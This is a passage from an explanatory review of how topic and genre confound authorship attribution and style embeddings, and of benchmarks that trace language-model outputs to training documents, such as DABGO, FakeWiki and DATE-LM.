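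For 12 of the 32 letters, either the frequency differed between topics or the difference between the authors depended on the topic. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about three such letters. Several of the 12 are common at the beginning of Greek words, so a subject's technical terms may affect how often they occur. Wang gives an example in English. If an author's known texts are about theatre, the letter pair "th" will be unusually frequent in them, and a classifier may attribute other people's texts about theatre to that author.

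Average sentence length hardly differed between articles about culture and articles about politics, but one author wrote longer sentences than the other in the culture articles and shorter ones in the politics articles. Someone who had only the culture articles would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who writes longer sentences in general.

With only 22 measurements that seemed unaffected by topic, accuracy was still 93% in identifying authors but fell to 49% in identifying topics. The two authors therefore differed in ways that had little to do with these two topics. However, Mikros and Argiri chose the 22 measurements using the same articles they tested them on, so other topics or authors might well have given a different list.

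### Testing authors on a new topic

Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution*, measured how much accuracy drops when the topic changes. In their first dataset, 21 people each wrote or spoke about six topics, including privacy rights and the legalisation of marijuana, in six genres, including online chat and essays. The second dataset contained opinion articles on four topics by 13 *Guardian* writers. They trained a classifier on texts about one topic, then tested it on other texts in the same genre, about either the same topic or a different one.

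On chat texts, a classifier using content words identified the author of 25.71% of those on the same topic as its training texts, but only 13.11% of those on a different topic. The table compares content words with other features. Guessing would be correct for 4.8% of the chat texts and essays and 7.7% of the newspaper articles.

| Features | Chat: same topic | New topic | Essays: same topic | New topic | Newspaper: same topic | New topic |
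|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 25.7% | 13.1% | 26.6% | 5.9% | 64.0% | 21.5% |
| Function words | 19.2% | 16.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Simple style counts | 41.9% | 27.5% | 15.7% | 14.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| Character sequences | 39.2% | 27.6% | 30.9% | 13.3% | 75.1% | 45.9% |

Content words could identify authors even when everyone wrote about the same topic, probably because people focus on different parts of it. One person might discuss the medical uses of marijuana and another the tax revenue it could raise. Those words help little when the same two people write about privacy rights, and for essays, accuracy fell almost to chance when the topic changed.

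Character sequences were among the best features on new topics, but they also lost much of their accuracy. They record spelling and punctuation, but they also record pieces of topic words, such as "rij" from "marijuana".

The same-topic results are probably too high, however. The first dataset had only one text per author for each topic and genre, and Sapkota and colleagues cut each text into five pieces. In the same-topic test, the classifier could therefore train on some pieces of a text and be tested on the rest, which might mention the same people or continue the same argument. Some of the drop in accuracy on a new topic may come from moving to a different text, whatever its topic. This could help explain why even function words did much worse on a new topic in phone interviews, where accuracy fell from 33.5% to 18.0%.

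Sapkota and colleagues also compared training on four texts about one topic with training on four texts about different topics. The varied texts gave better results on new topics in all 24 combinations of genre and feature. For character sequences in phone interviews, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. So authors have habits that persist across topics, and a classifier seems to learn more of them when each author's training texts cover different topics.

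### Same author or same conversation

Topic also passes for style in learned style embeddings. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained embeddings on comments from 100 subreddits (Reddit discussion forums). For each comment, they chose another by the same author and one by a different author, taken either from anywhere in the data, from the same subreddit or from the same conversation. They trained a version of the language model RoBERTa for each of these three sources, then tested every version on all three.

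They measured the results by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Different-author pairs used in training | Tested on pairs from anywhere | Same subreddit | Same conversation |
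|---|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa without this training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The model trained without control for topic scored highest on the easiest test. On the hardest, only RoBERTa without this training scored lower. The same-author pairs were identical in all three tests, so the model's drop from 0.79 to 0.58 came entirely from the choice of different-author pairs.

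Topic could contribute a lot to the trained model's performance. In the easiest test, both texts came from the same subreddit in 55% of the same-author pairs, compared with about 2% of the different-author pairs. A rule that ignored the text and gave a higher score to any pair from the same subreddit would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.02)/2, or about 0.77, which is nearly as high as the trained model's.

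In the hardest test, every different-author pair came from the same subreddit, so sharing a topic was now evidence against having the same author. The same rule would have an AUC of about 0.28, far worse than guessing. The model's score of 0.58 may therefore understate how much it had learned about style, because topic was misleading it. Some of the fall may also reflect style, since people in the same forum tend to pick up the same slang.

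The model trained on pairs from the same conversation could have learned the opposite rule, that similar content means different authors. Wegmann and colleagues argue that it didn't, because a model that had learned this rule would have done much worse on pairs drawn from anywhere. But content can still help such a model. For example, if one comment mentions "my husband" and another in the same conversation mentions "my wife", they probably have different authors.

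To test whether the embeddings favoured style over content, Wegmann and colleagues compared a sentence with two others, one in the same style but with different content, and one a paraphrase in a different style. RoBERTa placed the sentence closer to the one in the same style only 5% of the time. The best model trained without topic control did so 24% of the time, and the best model trained on same-conversation pairs did so 42% of the time, still less than half. The test is hard because paraphrases usually share many words with the original.

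Some of what this model learned also differs from what a literary critic would call style. When Wegmann and colleagues grouped comments by their embeddings, one group consisted largely of comments with curly apostrophes, and another of comments with no final punctuation. The shape of an apostrophe may indicate which phone or keyboard the author used.

### Topic and style in general text embeddings

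People who search training data by resemblance often use general text embeddings, which weren't trained to recognise authors. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compares how topic and style affect the embeddings from twelve models, using two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells the same story about a bus journey in 99 different styles. Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* consists of very short news items about varied events, all written in the same dry, ironic style.

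Icard and colleagues took 73 texts from Queneau's book and 73 from Fénéon's. They had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's various styles, which gave them all four combinations of fixed or varied topic with fixed or varied style. For each group, they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and measured their average distance from the group's centre. They repeated the experiment with English translations.

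Fénéon's original items, which vary in topic, were more spread out than Queneau's originals, which vary in style. This was true for nine of the twelve models in French and eleven in English, though one of the eleven differences wasn't statistically significant. Queneau's styles differ much more than those of most authors, so topic might dominate even more in ordinary writing. If so, searching for the training texts closest to a model's output would mostly find texts on the same subject, even if the user wanted texts in the same style.

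But there is no common unit for comparing a change of topic with a change of style, and reducing embeddings to two dimensions can distort distances. The evidence that style had an effect was also mixed. In English, GPT-4o's rewrites of the bus stories, all in one style, were significantly more spread out than Queneau's originals for six of the models.

### The topic confusion task

If a system names the wrong author for a text on a new topic, it may have matched the topic to someone else, or it may not have learned the author's style. An ordinary cross-topic test doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. The topics in the test may also not be very different. Wang describes a benchmark labelled cross-topic on which a model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.95.

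Altakrori and colleagues designed the topic confusion task to distinguish the two kinds of error. They collected 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors, with about ten per author on each of four topics: politics, society, the UK and the world. Each experiment works like this:

1. Choose twelve authors at random and divide them into two groups of six.
2. Choose two topics, such as politics and society. Train the classifier on the first group's articles about politics and the second group's articles about society.
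3. Use articles on the other two topics to adjust the classifier's settings.
4. Test it with the topics swapped, on the first group's articles about society and the second group's articles about politics.

Suppose the classifier has to identify the author of an article about society by someone in the first group. In training, only the second group wrote about society, so a classifier that relies on topic will name someone from that group. Altakrori and colleagues call this a cross-group error. In a same-group error, the classifier names another member of the first group. Topic can't easily explain that mistake, so the classifier probably failed to distinguish the two authors' styles.

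They ran 100 such experiments with different authors and topics. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of errors that were cross-group. A wrong answer chosen at random would be cross-group 55% of the time, because six of the eleven wrong authors are in the other group.

| Features | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group share of errors |
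|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style counts | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Part-of-speech patterns | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| Part-of-speech patterns and style counts | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 59% |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
| Word sequences, part-of-speech patterns and style counts | 80.3% | 7.1% | 12.6% | 64% |
| RoBERTa, one model per author | 57.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 83% |
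| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 55% |

Style counts (371 measurements of vocabulary, characters and syntax) and word sequences were almost equally accurate, but the classifier made different mistakes with each. The style counts contained too little information to distinguish some authors, but topic hardly affected which wrong author the classifier chose. With word sequences, the classifier was much better at telling apart authors in the same group, but topic often led it to choose an author from the other group.

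Part-of-speech patterns performed best among the single feature types in the table, with higher accuracy and fewer cross-group errors than character sequences. Adding these patterns and the style counts to word sequences raised accuracy from 62.5% to 80.3%, almost entirely by reducing cross-group errors. The highest accuracy, 83.3%, came from the same combination with the letters of rarer words replaced by asterisks.

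Whether the swap is more challenging than an ordinary cross-topic test, as *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation* (2024) describes it, depends on the features. Accuracy with word sequences fell from 77.7% in an ordinary cross-topic test on the same articles to 62.5% after the swap, while accuracy with style counts was about the same in both.

An ordinary test can also miss large differences between methods. In one version, Altakrori and colleagues adapted a separate copy of the language model BERT to each author and attributed each text to the author whose copy gave it the highest probability, after a correction that used the unlabelled test articles. This method scored 71.1% in the ordinary cross-topic test, and part-of-speech patterns scored 71.0%. After the swap, BERT made cross-group errors 39.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for part-of-speech patterns.

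Altakrori and colleagues suggest that language models do badly because they give similar embeddings to words with similar meanings. "Color" and "colour" mean the same thing, but the spelling may help to identify the author. The models also had only about ten training articles per author, but a lack of data should make it hard to tell any two authors apart, and RoBERTa made no more same-group errors than word sequences did. RoBERTa had apparently learned something about the individual authors, but topic often outweighed it.

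A classifier could still answer correctly in this task without recognising a style. If a columnist brings up the same politicians or the same cause in every article, whatever its topic, the classifier could identify the columnist by those words even after the swap.

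## Genre, and attempts to measure style apart from subject matter

The columnists in the topic confusion task changed subject, but they always wrote articles for the same newspaper. A change of genre affects more of the text. Someone might write a recipe and then describe the dinner in a letter to a friend. The recipe consists of short commands ("Whisk the eggs. Add the flour."), with no "I" and hardly any past tense. The letter has long sentences, many commas, and "I", "we" or "was" in almost every line. The same person's two texts therefore differ in function words, sentence length and punctuation, which stylometry relies on because they seem to have little to do with subject matter.

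In an early study that Wang describes, Baayen and colleagues (1996) compared texts by their common words and found that the two largest patterns of variation mainly reflected genre, with differences between authors appearing only in the third largest. Crime fiction by different writers was similar, while one writer's literary criticism was unlike his own crime fiction. Herring and Paolillo (2006) found that diary entries in weblogs used the first person more, and entries commenting on outside material used the third person more. This difference between types of entry explained patterns that might otherwise have looked like differences between male and female writers.

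Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) compared attribution across topics with attribution across genres, using texts by the same 21 people Sapkota and colleagues later studied. A classifier trained on five topics identified the author of 94% of the texts on a sixth topic. When they held out a genre instead, accuracy was 82%. Kestemont and colleagues (2012) tested authorship verification on five English authors. They got 96% of decisions right when both texts were prose, 84% when both were plays, and 77% when one was prose and the other a play. By F1, which penalizes both missed and false matches, the scores were 95, 62 and 56. The cross-genre scores are therefore far below those for prose but only a little below those for plays, on which the method already performed poorly.

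### Masking topic words

Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, try to remove topic from a text before any comparison takes place. Their program keeps punctuation, function words, auxiliary verbs, contractions and linking phrases such as "in contrast". It replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech. In this example, # stands for a noun, § for a name, Ø for a verb and © for an adverb:

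| Before | After |
|---|---|
| However, the doctor quickly examined both patients in Vienna. | However, the # © Ø both # in §. |
| However, the committee narrowly rejected both budgets in Paris. | However, the # © Ø both # in §. |

After masking, a verification method can't distinguish medicine from politics, or "doctor" from "physician", although a preference for one of those two words might help identify the author. Masking doesn't hide genre, because a masked recipe still consists of short commands without "I".

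Halvani and Graner tested six verification methods on seven collections of texts. In 34 of the 42 combinations, the methods did better with POSNoise than with TextDistortion, an older mask that replaces infrequent words with asterisks, and accuracy rose by up to 10%. But Wang points out that in most combinations, the methods did even better on the original, unmasked text.

Masking has helped more when the test involved a clear change of topic or genre. On *Guardian* articles, Stamatatos (2017) found that TextDistortion raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% on new topics and from 39.4% to 58.9% on new genres. On a different collection, where the topic stayed the same, it lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%. Sundararajan and Woodard (2018) masked only names, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 80.3% across topics and from 69.8% to 82.6% across genres. The gain across genres probably comes from reducing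 the effect of subject differences that accompany a change of genre, since hiding names doesn't change sentence length or pronouns. When they masked common nouns, accuracy hardly changed across topics, but it fell from 64.8% to 50.5% on texts from the film site IMDb.

These gains come from fairly simple models that count words or characters. With learned style embeddings, fixed masks have mostly made results worse. Wang notes that no study has yet tested several masks on both types of model with the same texts, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

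### Choosing training pairs so that topic can't help

Instead of changing the texts, Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, change which texts a style embedding learns from. As Wegmann and colleagues showed, such a model may otherwise learn to tell authors apart by topic. Here is how their system, SADIRI, changes the examples:

| | Same author | Different authors |
|---|---|---|
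| Before | Two posts about baseball | A post about baseball and a post about tax law |
| After | A post about baseball and a post about baking bread | Two posts about baseball |

For each author, SADIRI uses the two documents that a general text embedding rates as least similar, and it drops the author if those two have a cosine similarity above 0.2. It then groups authors so that each has a document close to documents by others in the group. It measures closeness with the embeddings from its previous round of training, so each round concentrates on the authors that the model currently confuses.

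Fincke and Boschee tested this on documents by writers whom IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had commissioned to write in several genres, including board-game reviews and instructions. Given one document, the system ranked a large collection, and it succeeded if at least one of the top eight results was by the same author. All the versions in the table were trained on the same eight sources, none of which contained work in several genres by the same author.

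| Training method | Success within a genre | Success across genres |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, content words masked | 45.9% | 19.9% |
| Random pairs | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Similar authors grouped together | 71.3% | 31.1% |
| Similar authors grouped, and dissimilar documents chosen for each author (SADIRI) | 66.4% | 36.7% |

The rise from 22.5% to 36.7% is a relative improvement of 62.7%, calculated from unrounded figures, but the system still fails on nearly two thirds of cross-genre searches. Grouping similar authors accounts for more than half of the gain and also helps within a genre. Choosing dissimilar documents helps across genres but lowers success within one. This step also halves the number of authors in training, but that doesn't explain the loss, because success within a genre was 65.0% when Fincke and Boschee kept nearly all the authors and still chose their least similar documents.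 The loss is more likely to occur because people return to their favourite subjects, and a model that has learned to disregard subjects can't use that clue.

### Pairs with the same content in different styles

StyleDistance, which Patel and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on finding suitable pairs among existing texts. As Wang describes it, the training data includes synthetic sentences that keep the same meaning while one feature of style varies, such as formality or the use of contractions. A training example might look like this:

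| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Starting sentence | I don't think the bus is coming. |
| Same style, different content | She can't find her keys. |
| Same content, different style | I do not think the bus is coming. |

The model learns to place the first sentence closer to the second than to the third, a task on which matching by content would always give the wrong answer.

StyleDistance scores 85% on a test that matches sentences by attributes such as formality, but it is much worse at identifying authors. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared six representations of style on documents by 40,000 authors. With the paper's best model of each author, StyleDistance placed the true author among the top eight candidates for 34% of documents, compared with 78% for SADIRI and 57% for LUAR, an embedding trained on Reddit authors without controlling for topic.

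One explanation is that StyleDistance measures general attributes that many people share, whereas an author's habits may involve features that the synthetic sentences don't cover. Some of LUAR's success may also come from content. On *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, LUAR had the highest score for finding texts by the same author, 77.6. But when it had to choose between a text in the same style and one with the same content, it scored 0.106, where guessing would score 0.5. No model did well on both tests. The embedding that Wegmann and colleagues trained on same-conversation pairs scored 0.323 on the choice between style and content, but only 45.9 on finding texts by the same author.

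### Modelling an author as several styles

Most attribution systems compare a new document with an author's individual documents or with their average. An average may be a poor description of someone who writes both formal reports and jokes. Yadav and colleagues therefore describe each author as a mixture of clusters in the embedding space:

p(document | author) = Σₖ πₖ · N(d; μₖ, Σₖ),

where d is the document's embedding, N is a normal distribution with centre μₖ and spread Σₖ, and πₖ is the share of the author's writing that belongs to cluster k.

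The researchers took 10,000 authors from each of four sources: Reddit, books, mailing lists and Wikipedia. For each author, they fitted mixtures of one to seven clusters to 50 documents, then used another 25 documents to choose the number of clusters. A single cluster best described 21% of authors, while 61% had two to four clusters and 18% had five or more. Using these mixtures instead of a single cluster for every author raised success from 76% to 78% with SADIRI and from 29% to 34% with StyleDistance.

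The clusters might represent topics instead of styles. An author who writes about football and cooking could have one cluster for each. Yadav and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gains, because StyleDistance gained the most and its training was designed to separate style from topic. They also tested the SADIRI version on 2,669 Reddit authors, using different subreddits for each author's training and test documents. The true author was among the top eight for 68.4% of documents, compared with 75.1% when they split the same authors' documents at random.

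So most of what the model had learned carried over to new communities, although different subreddits can cover related subjects. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in accuracy may mean some confounding with context remains. The test also used only the mixture model, so it didn't check whether the mixture loses its advantage over a single cluster in new communities, as it should if the clusters are mainly topics.

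Yadav and colleagues also studied over 2,000 people who had written both Wikipedia articles and posts on the articles' discussion pages. Those who were easiest to identify from articles were the hardest to identify from discussions. They conclude that consistency in one genre doesn't guarantee consistency in another. But each person's training documents reflected how much they wrote on each type of page, so the model of someone who mostly edits articles would fit article writing well and discussion posts badly, even if everyone's style changed by the same amount between the two.

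### Whether authors have a style apart from context

Linguists disagree about what these systems detect. One view is that everyone has an idiolect, a personal version of the language that persists from one situation to another. Grieve (2023), whose argument Wang summarises, accepts that stylometry can identify authors but thinks it mostly detects register, the kind of language that suits a particular purpose, audience and medium. In his example, function words distinguish two columnists from similar backgrounds at the same newspaper because one tends to tell stories about past events and the other tends to explain, using more heavily modified nouns.

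If Grieve is right, removing the effects of register would also remove much of what distinguishes the columnists. A reader might well consider storytelling to be part of the first columnist's style. The same problem arises with subject matter. Accuracy on IMDb texts fell by 14 points when Sundararajan and Woodard masked common nouns, but the lost information could have been the authors' favourite subjects, their preferences among synonyms, or both. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on only an author's content words, or only their function words, still capture patterns specific to that author.

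There is good evidence that some differences in style don't depend on content. Liu and colleagues (2026) used parallel translations of the Bible, which have the same content. A classifier that could rely on content during training scored 94.9%, but fell to 55.3% (guessing would score 50%) when content was no longer informative. A classifier that couldn't use content in training scored about 87% in both tests. Barlow and Nini (2025) had 18 people summarise the same text twice, thirty days apart. Each person used at least one sequence of seven to nine characters that appeared in both of their summaries and in nobody else's.

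Both experiments used only one genre, so they don't show that a personal style survives a change of register. SADIRI's cross-genre results suggest that some of it does, at least for some writers. Wang proposes testing one representation on the same authors in different genres, on different authors in the same conversation, and on parallel texts with fixed content. These tests would show which differences between authors persist as each part of the context changes. They might not settle the dispute, because researchers would still have to decide whether a habitual choice of register belongs to the person or to the situation.

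### Style measures in training data attribution

No published study seems to have ranked a language model's training documents with a style embedding and then checked the ranking by removing documents or by comparing it with influence scores. The twelve methods that Schoenegger and Roth compared include two general text embeddings but no measure of style. Researchers have built embeddings specifically for artistic style in images.

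The closest study for text is Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues' *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works. They then prompted it with a sentence by each author, from a passage it hadn't trained on, and looked for the training passages that influenced its continuation.

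Their method, DABGO, reverses the usual question and measures how training on the output would affect the training passages. This is reasonable because the product in the influence function, ∇L(output)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L(z), stays the same if the output and the passage swap places. DABGO makes one copy of the model more likely to produce the output and another copy less likely, with ten training steps each. A passage's score is

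|loss in the first copy − loss in the second copy|.

Because the score ignores the sign, a passage that made the output less likely can rank as highly as one that made it more likely.

Berdoz and colleagues evaluated the rankings with a version of the tail-patch test that trains on all the top passages together and counts changes in the output's probability in either direction. For comparison, they did the same with a model trained on Wikipedia, where style varies little. These are the average changes for the top 20 passages:

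| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| TrackStar | 10.3% | 60.6% |
| BM25 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| Gecko, a general text embedding | 14.5% | 258.5% |
| DABGO | 76.7% | 470.7% |

A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so the largest averages must come mainly from increases. Gecko did much worse than BM25 on Wikipedia but much better on the books, where it also beat DABGO with only the top one, three or seven passages.

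For four of the outputs, they also removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the outputs was higher after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This does test causal influence, but on very few outputs. The training passages overlapped by half, so removing a passage could leave all its text in the passages on either side. That would favour a method that tends to return neighbouring passages together.

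Berdoz and colleagues call this "stylistic attribution", but the experiment doesn't separate style from subject. In their example, the prompt came from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, and the model continued it with a confused battle scene in the first person. DABGO's and Gecko's top passages were both first-person battle scenes from the same novel. They share the prompt's author, but also its narrator, war and vocabulary. To find out whether style mattered, one could remove Roe's passages about other subjects and compare the effect with removing battle scenes by other novelists.

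### What a stylistic match can show

Without such tests, a match in style between an output and an author's work is evidence of resemblance, and its strength depends on how many other people write the same way. Suppose the training data includes 500 thriller writers, and a test wrongly matches 5% of pairs by different thriller writers. An output in the style of one of them would also match about 25 others. The test might wrongly match very few pairs of a thriller and a cookery column, so an error rate measured on random pairs of authors would make the match look much stronger than it is.

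The choice of measure matters too. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses general text embeddings to compare passages from books on the same subject. Even with passages of 500 to 3,000 words, similarity scores for passages by the same author overlapped substantially with those for passages by different authors.

A match is most informative when the output resembles one author more than it resembles others who write in the same genre about the same subjects. Even this doesn't show that the author's work was necessary, since the model could have learned the same style from similar writers. A match with an author's overall style also doesn't identify which of the author's documents had an effect, but it can help an experimenter decide which author's documents to remove as a group.

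The absence of a stylistic match is weak evidence that an author had no influence. Wang describes an experiment in which Icard and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise French literary authors. It was right 96.6% of the time on the authors' own texts but only 66.4% on imitations by language models. Its accuracy on imitations of Proust was 84.4% for a Mistral model and 49.0% for a GPT model. Whether an author's style is recognisable in an output therefore depends partly on the model that wrote it.

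Influence scores can also change while the style stays recognisable. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and Smith, 2026) altered a small language model after training so that payments based on TRAK scores fell by 62.5% for all authors. Another language model judged that the altered model could still write in their styles.

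## Finding the source among documents on the same topic

A stylistic match is more informative when the other candidates write about the same subjects, and something similar is true of facts. If several documents cover a topic but only some contain the answer, a search that only matches the topic can't identify the source. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) applies this idea in FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. The task is to rank documents by how well they support a model's answer to a question.

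Three language models wrote the articles, which describe people, places, objects and events that don't exist. Li and colleagues then trained nine existing models, with 1.1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the articles but not on the test questions. Because the facts are invented, a model that answers correctly must have learned the answer from the new articles or guessed it, whereas thousands of earlier pages could be responsible for its answer about a real fact, such as the Moon's diameter.

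For each article, a language model also wrote five questions with very short answers and several new versions of the text. The question might be "What metal is the float of the Ostrel Tide Clock made of?", with the answer "Copper". The versions could then look like this:

| Version | Text | Counts as a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The Ostrel Tide Clock stands in Ostrel harbour. Built by Maren Tolk in 1841, it runs on a copper float that rises and falls with the sea. | Yes |
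| Paraphrase | In 1841, Maren Tolk gave the port of Ostrel a timepiece powered by the tide, which lifts and lowers a piece of hollow copper. | Yes |
| Decoy | The Ostrel Tide Clock stands in Ostrel harbour. Built long ago, it runs on a float that rises and falls with the sea. | No |
| Hidden answer | The Velden Theatre seats 400 people (its dome is the colour of old pennies). | Yes |

The question shares as many words with the decoy as with the original, so only the answer distinguishes them. The paraphrase states the fact but matches the question's wording less well. For the last version, Li and colleagues asked for the meaning of each answer inside an article on an unrelated subject, with no mention of the question. The theatre sentence hints at copper but doesn't mention a clock, so this version is a doubtful source for the answer.

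### ScoringModel and SteerFuse

ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns to place an answer close to its source. Its input is the target model's internal states, a general text embedding called SBERT, or both. It turns the answer and each document into lists of 512 numbers, and the score s is the cosine similarity of the two lists multiplied by 20. Training minimizes

−log [exp s(answer, source) / (exp s(answer, source) + Σ exp s(answer, wrong document))],

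which is small only when the source scores well above the wrong documents. These include the decoys, which do the same job as same-conversation pairs in authorship verification by making topic less useful as a clue. Li and colleagues trained the network on answers about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

SteerFuse needs no such training. It asks whether the answer would become more probable if the finished model's internal state moved towards the state that a document produces. Testing this for every document would be slow, so the method approximates it:

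1. Have the model read each document, and average its last-layer activations into one direction.
2. Add up the output layer's weights for the tokens in the answer. The sum points roughly towards states that make those tokens more probable.
3. Score each document by the cosine between the two directions.
4. Combine this score with the SBERT similarity between the document and the question and answer.

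Li and colleagues tested the original questions and four transformed versions that make the source harder to find. The table shows how often at least one source was among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models. The baseline is whichever of eleven retrieval methods did best for each model and type of question.

| Questions | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
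| Transformed (average of four versions) | 32.7% | 35.5% | 46.0% |
| All five | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues compare only seven baselines. The best of these averages 35.0%, and ScoringModel leads by 15.7 points on transformed questions instead of about 13. On the hardest transformed version, even ScoringModel found a source only 17.7% of the time.

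The comparison may overstate ScoringModel's advantage. For four of the models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B), SteerFuse's recall on the original questions is about twice that of the SBERT baseline it builds on. Yet Li and colleagues report that the activation score is weak on its own and that combining it with SBERT gains only 2.0 points on average over the better of the two. These figures are inconsistent unless the SBERT baseline for those four models differs from the SBERT ranking inside SteerFuse. ScoringModel's lead on transformed questions averages 21 points for the same four models and 7 points for the other five. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models' internal states contain more information about sources, but Qwen2.5-7B is about as large as these four, and ScoringModel's lead for it was only 8.8 points.

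Recall in the top ten is also a weak test of whether a method can reject decoys. A search that only recognises the topic would return both the article about the clock and its decoy, and would succeed as long as the article was somewhere in the ten. Ranking the source first is harder. On the original questions, for the five models without the discrepancy, ScoringModel and the SBERT baseline each did this about 48% of the time. On the transformed questions, ScoringModel did slightly better than the best baseline, at 27% versus 25%.

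Li and colleagues did not include BM25 among their eleven baselines. The two keyword methods they tested measure how much two whole texts overlap, which is very little when one is a short answer and the other is an article. These methods found almost no sources. BM25 might do much better, as it did on Yu and colleagues' invented functions, because the articles contain unusual invented names.

### A known source is not a known cause

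When a model correctly answers a question about an invented fact that is hard to guess, the article and its other versions together very probably caused the answer. However, Li and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct. If the model wrongly says that the float is bronze, the article isn't the source of that word, but ranking the article highly would apparently still count as a success.

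Even when a model answers correctly, the benchmark doesn't show which version of the article caused the answer. Li and colleagues trained the models on the original articles and their variants together, so if either the original or the paraphrase were removed, a model could still learn the answer from the other. A decoy could also have more influence than its label suggests, because repeating the clock's name and mentioning its float might help the model learn what the other versions say about them. A method that ranked this decoy highly could be measuring influence correctly and still be marked wrong by the benchmark.

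Neither new method compares the model with one trained without the document. SteerFuse comes closer to a causal test than a text search does, but it estimates how a document affects a trained model that reads it, and a document can have that effect even if it wasn't in the training data. Li and colleagues write that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim", treat influence as a complementary question, and didn't test any influence methods. A useful next experiment would be to retrain the model twice, once without an article and all its supporting versions, and once with only the decoy removed.

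### Influence methods against simple baselines

DATE-LM, the benchmark from Jiao and colleagues, compares influence methods with similarity searches. Its three tasks are selecting useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts.

For the first task, each method selected 100,000 of a million web passages for further training of a 1-billion-parameter model. In the later of two stages tested, average accuracy on seven tests was about 50.3% with passages chosen by BM25 or gradient similarity, and 49.8% with random passages. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as BM25. A classifier that rates educational value did best, at 50.6%. When Jiao and colleagues selected fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient similarity did slightly worse than random selection on all three target tests. A method based on the similarity of the model's internal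 states beat gradient similarity by 1.4 to 4.0 points.

The second task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe conversations hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version adds decoys in which the user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three collections of unsafe data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one less than 0.02.

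| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similar style even when the intent differs. A refusal should make a harmful answer less probable, so an accurate influence score would usually be negative. But a refusal may also teach the model words that a harmful answer would use, so it could have some positive influence.

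They also removed the 30 examples that some of the methods ranked highest from the data without refusals, then retrained the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS was much worse than internal similarity at finding unsafe examples, yet removing LESS's top 30 examples led to fewer harmful answers on all three collections. The differences may be partly due to chance. On one collection, removing internal similarity's top 30 raised the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 74%.

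The third task includes the test described earlier, in which Jiao and colleagues replaced some answers with false ones, such as Italy with Canada. Shared words can mislead here, because a true sentence about Canada contains the same answer as the false claim but didn't teach the model the substitution. On Llama-3.1-8B, internal similarity and gradient cosine found almost the same share of the sources in their top 50 (62.5% and 62.6%). But after retraining without the top ten examples for each altered name, the model still gave the false answers 20% of the time when the examples were ranked by internal similarity, compared with 1% for gradient cosine.

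Methods with equal recall can therefore differ greatly in how well they find causes. This comparison is stronger evidence than the absolute figures, because some of the fall may come from retraining alone. Jiao and colleagues tested only questions that the original model had answered falsely in all five attempts, and they report no retraining with random examples removed. The gap was smallest on Pythia-1B, where the rates were 13.3% and 12.7%.

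### Searching for support openly

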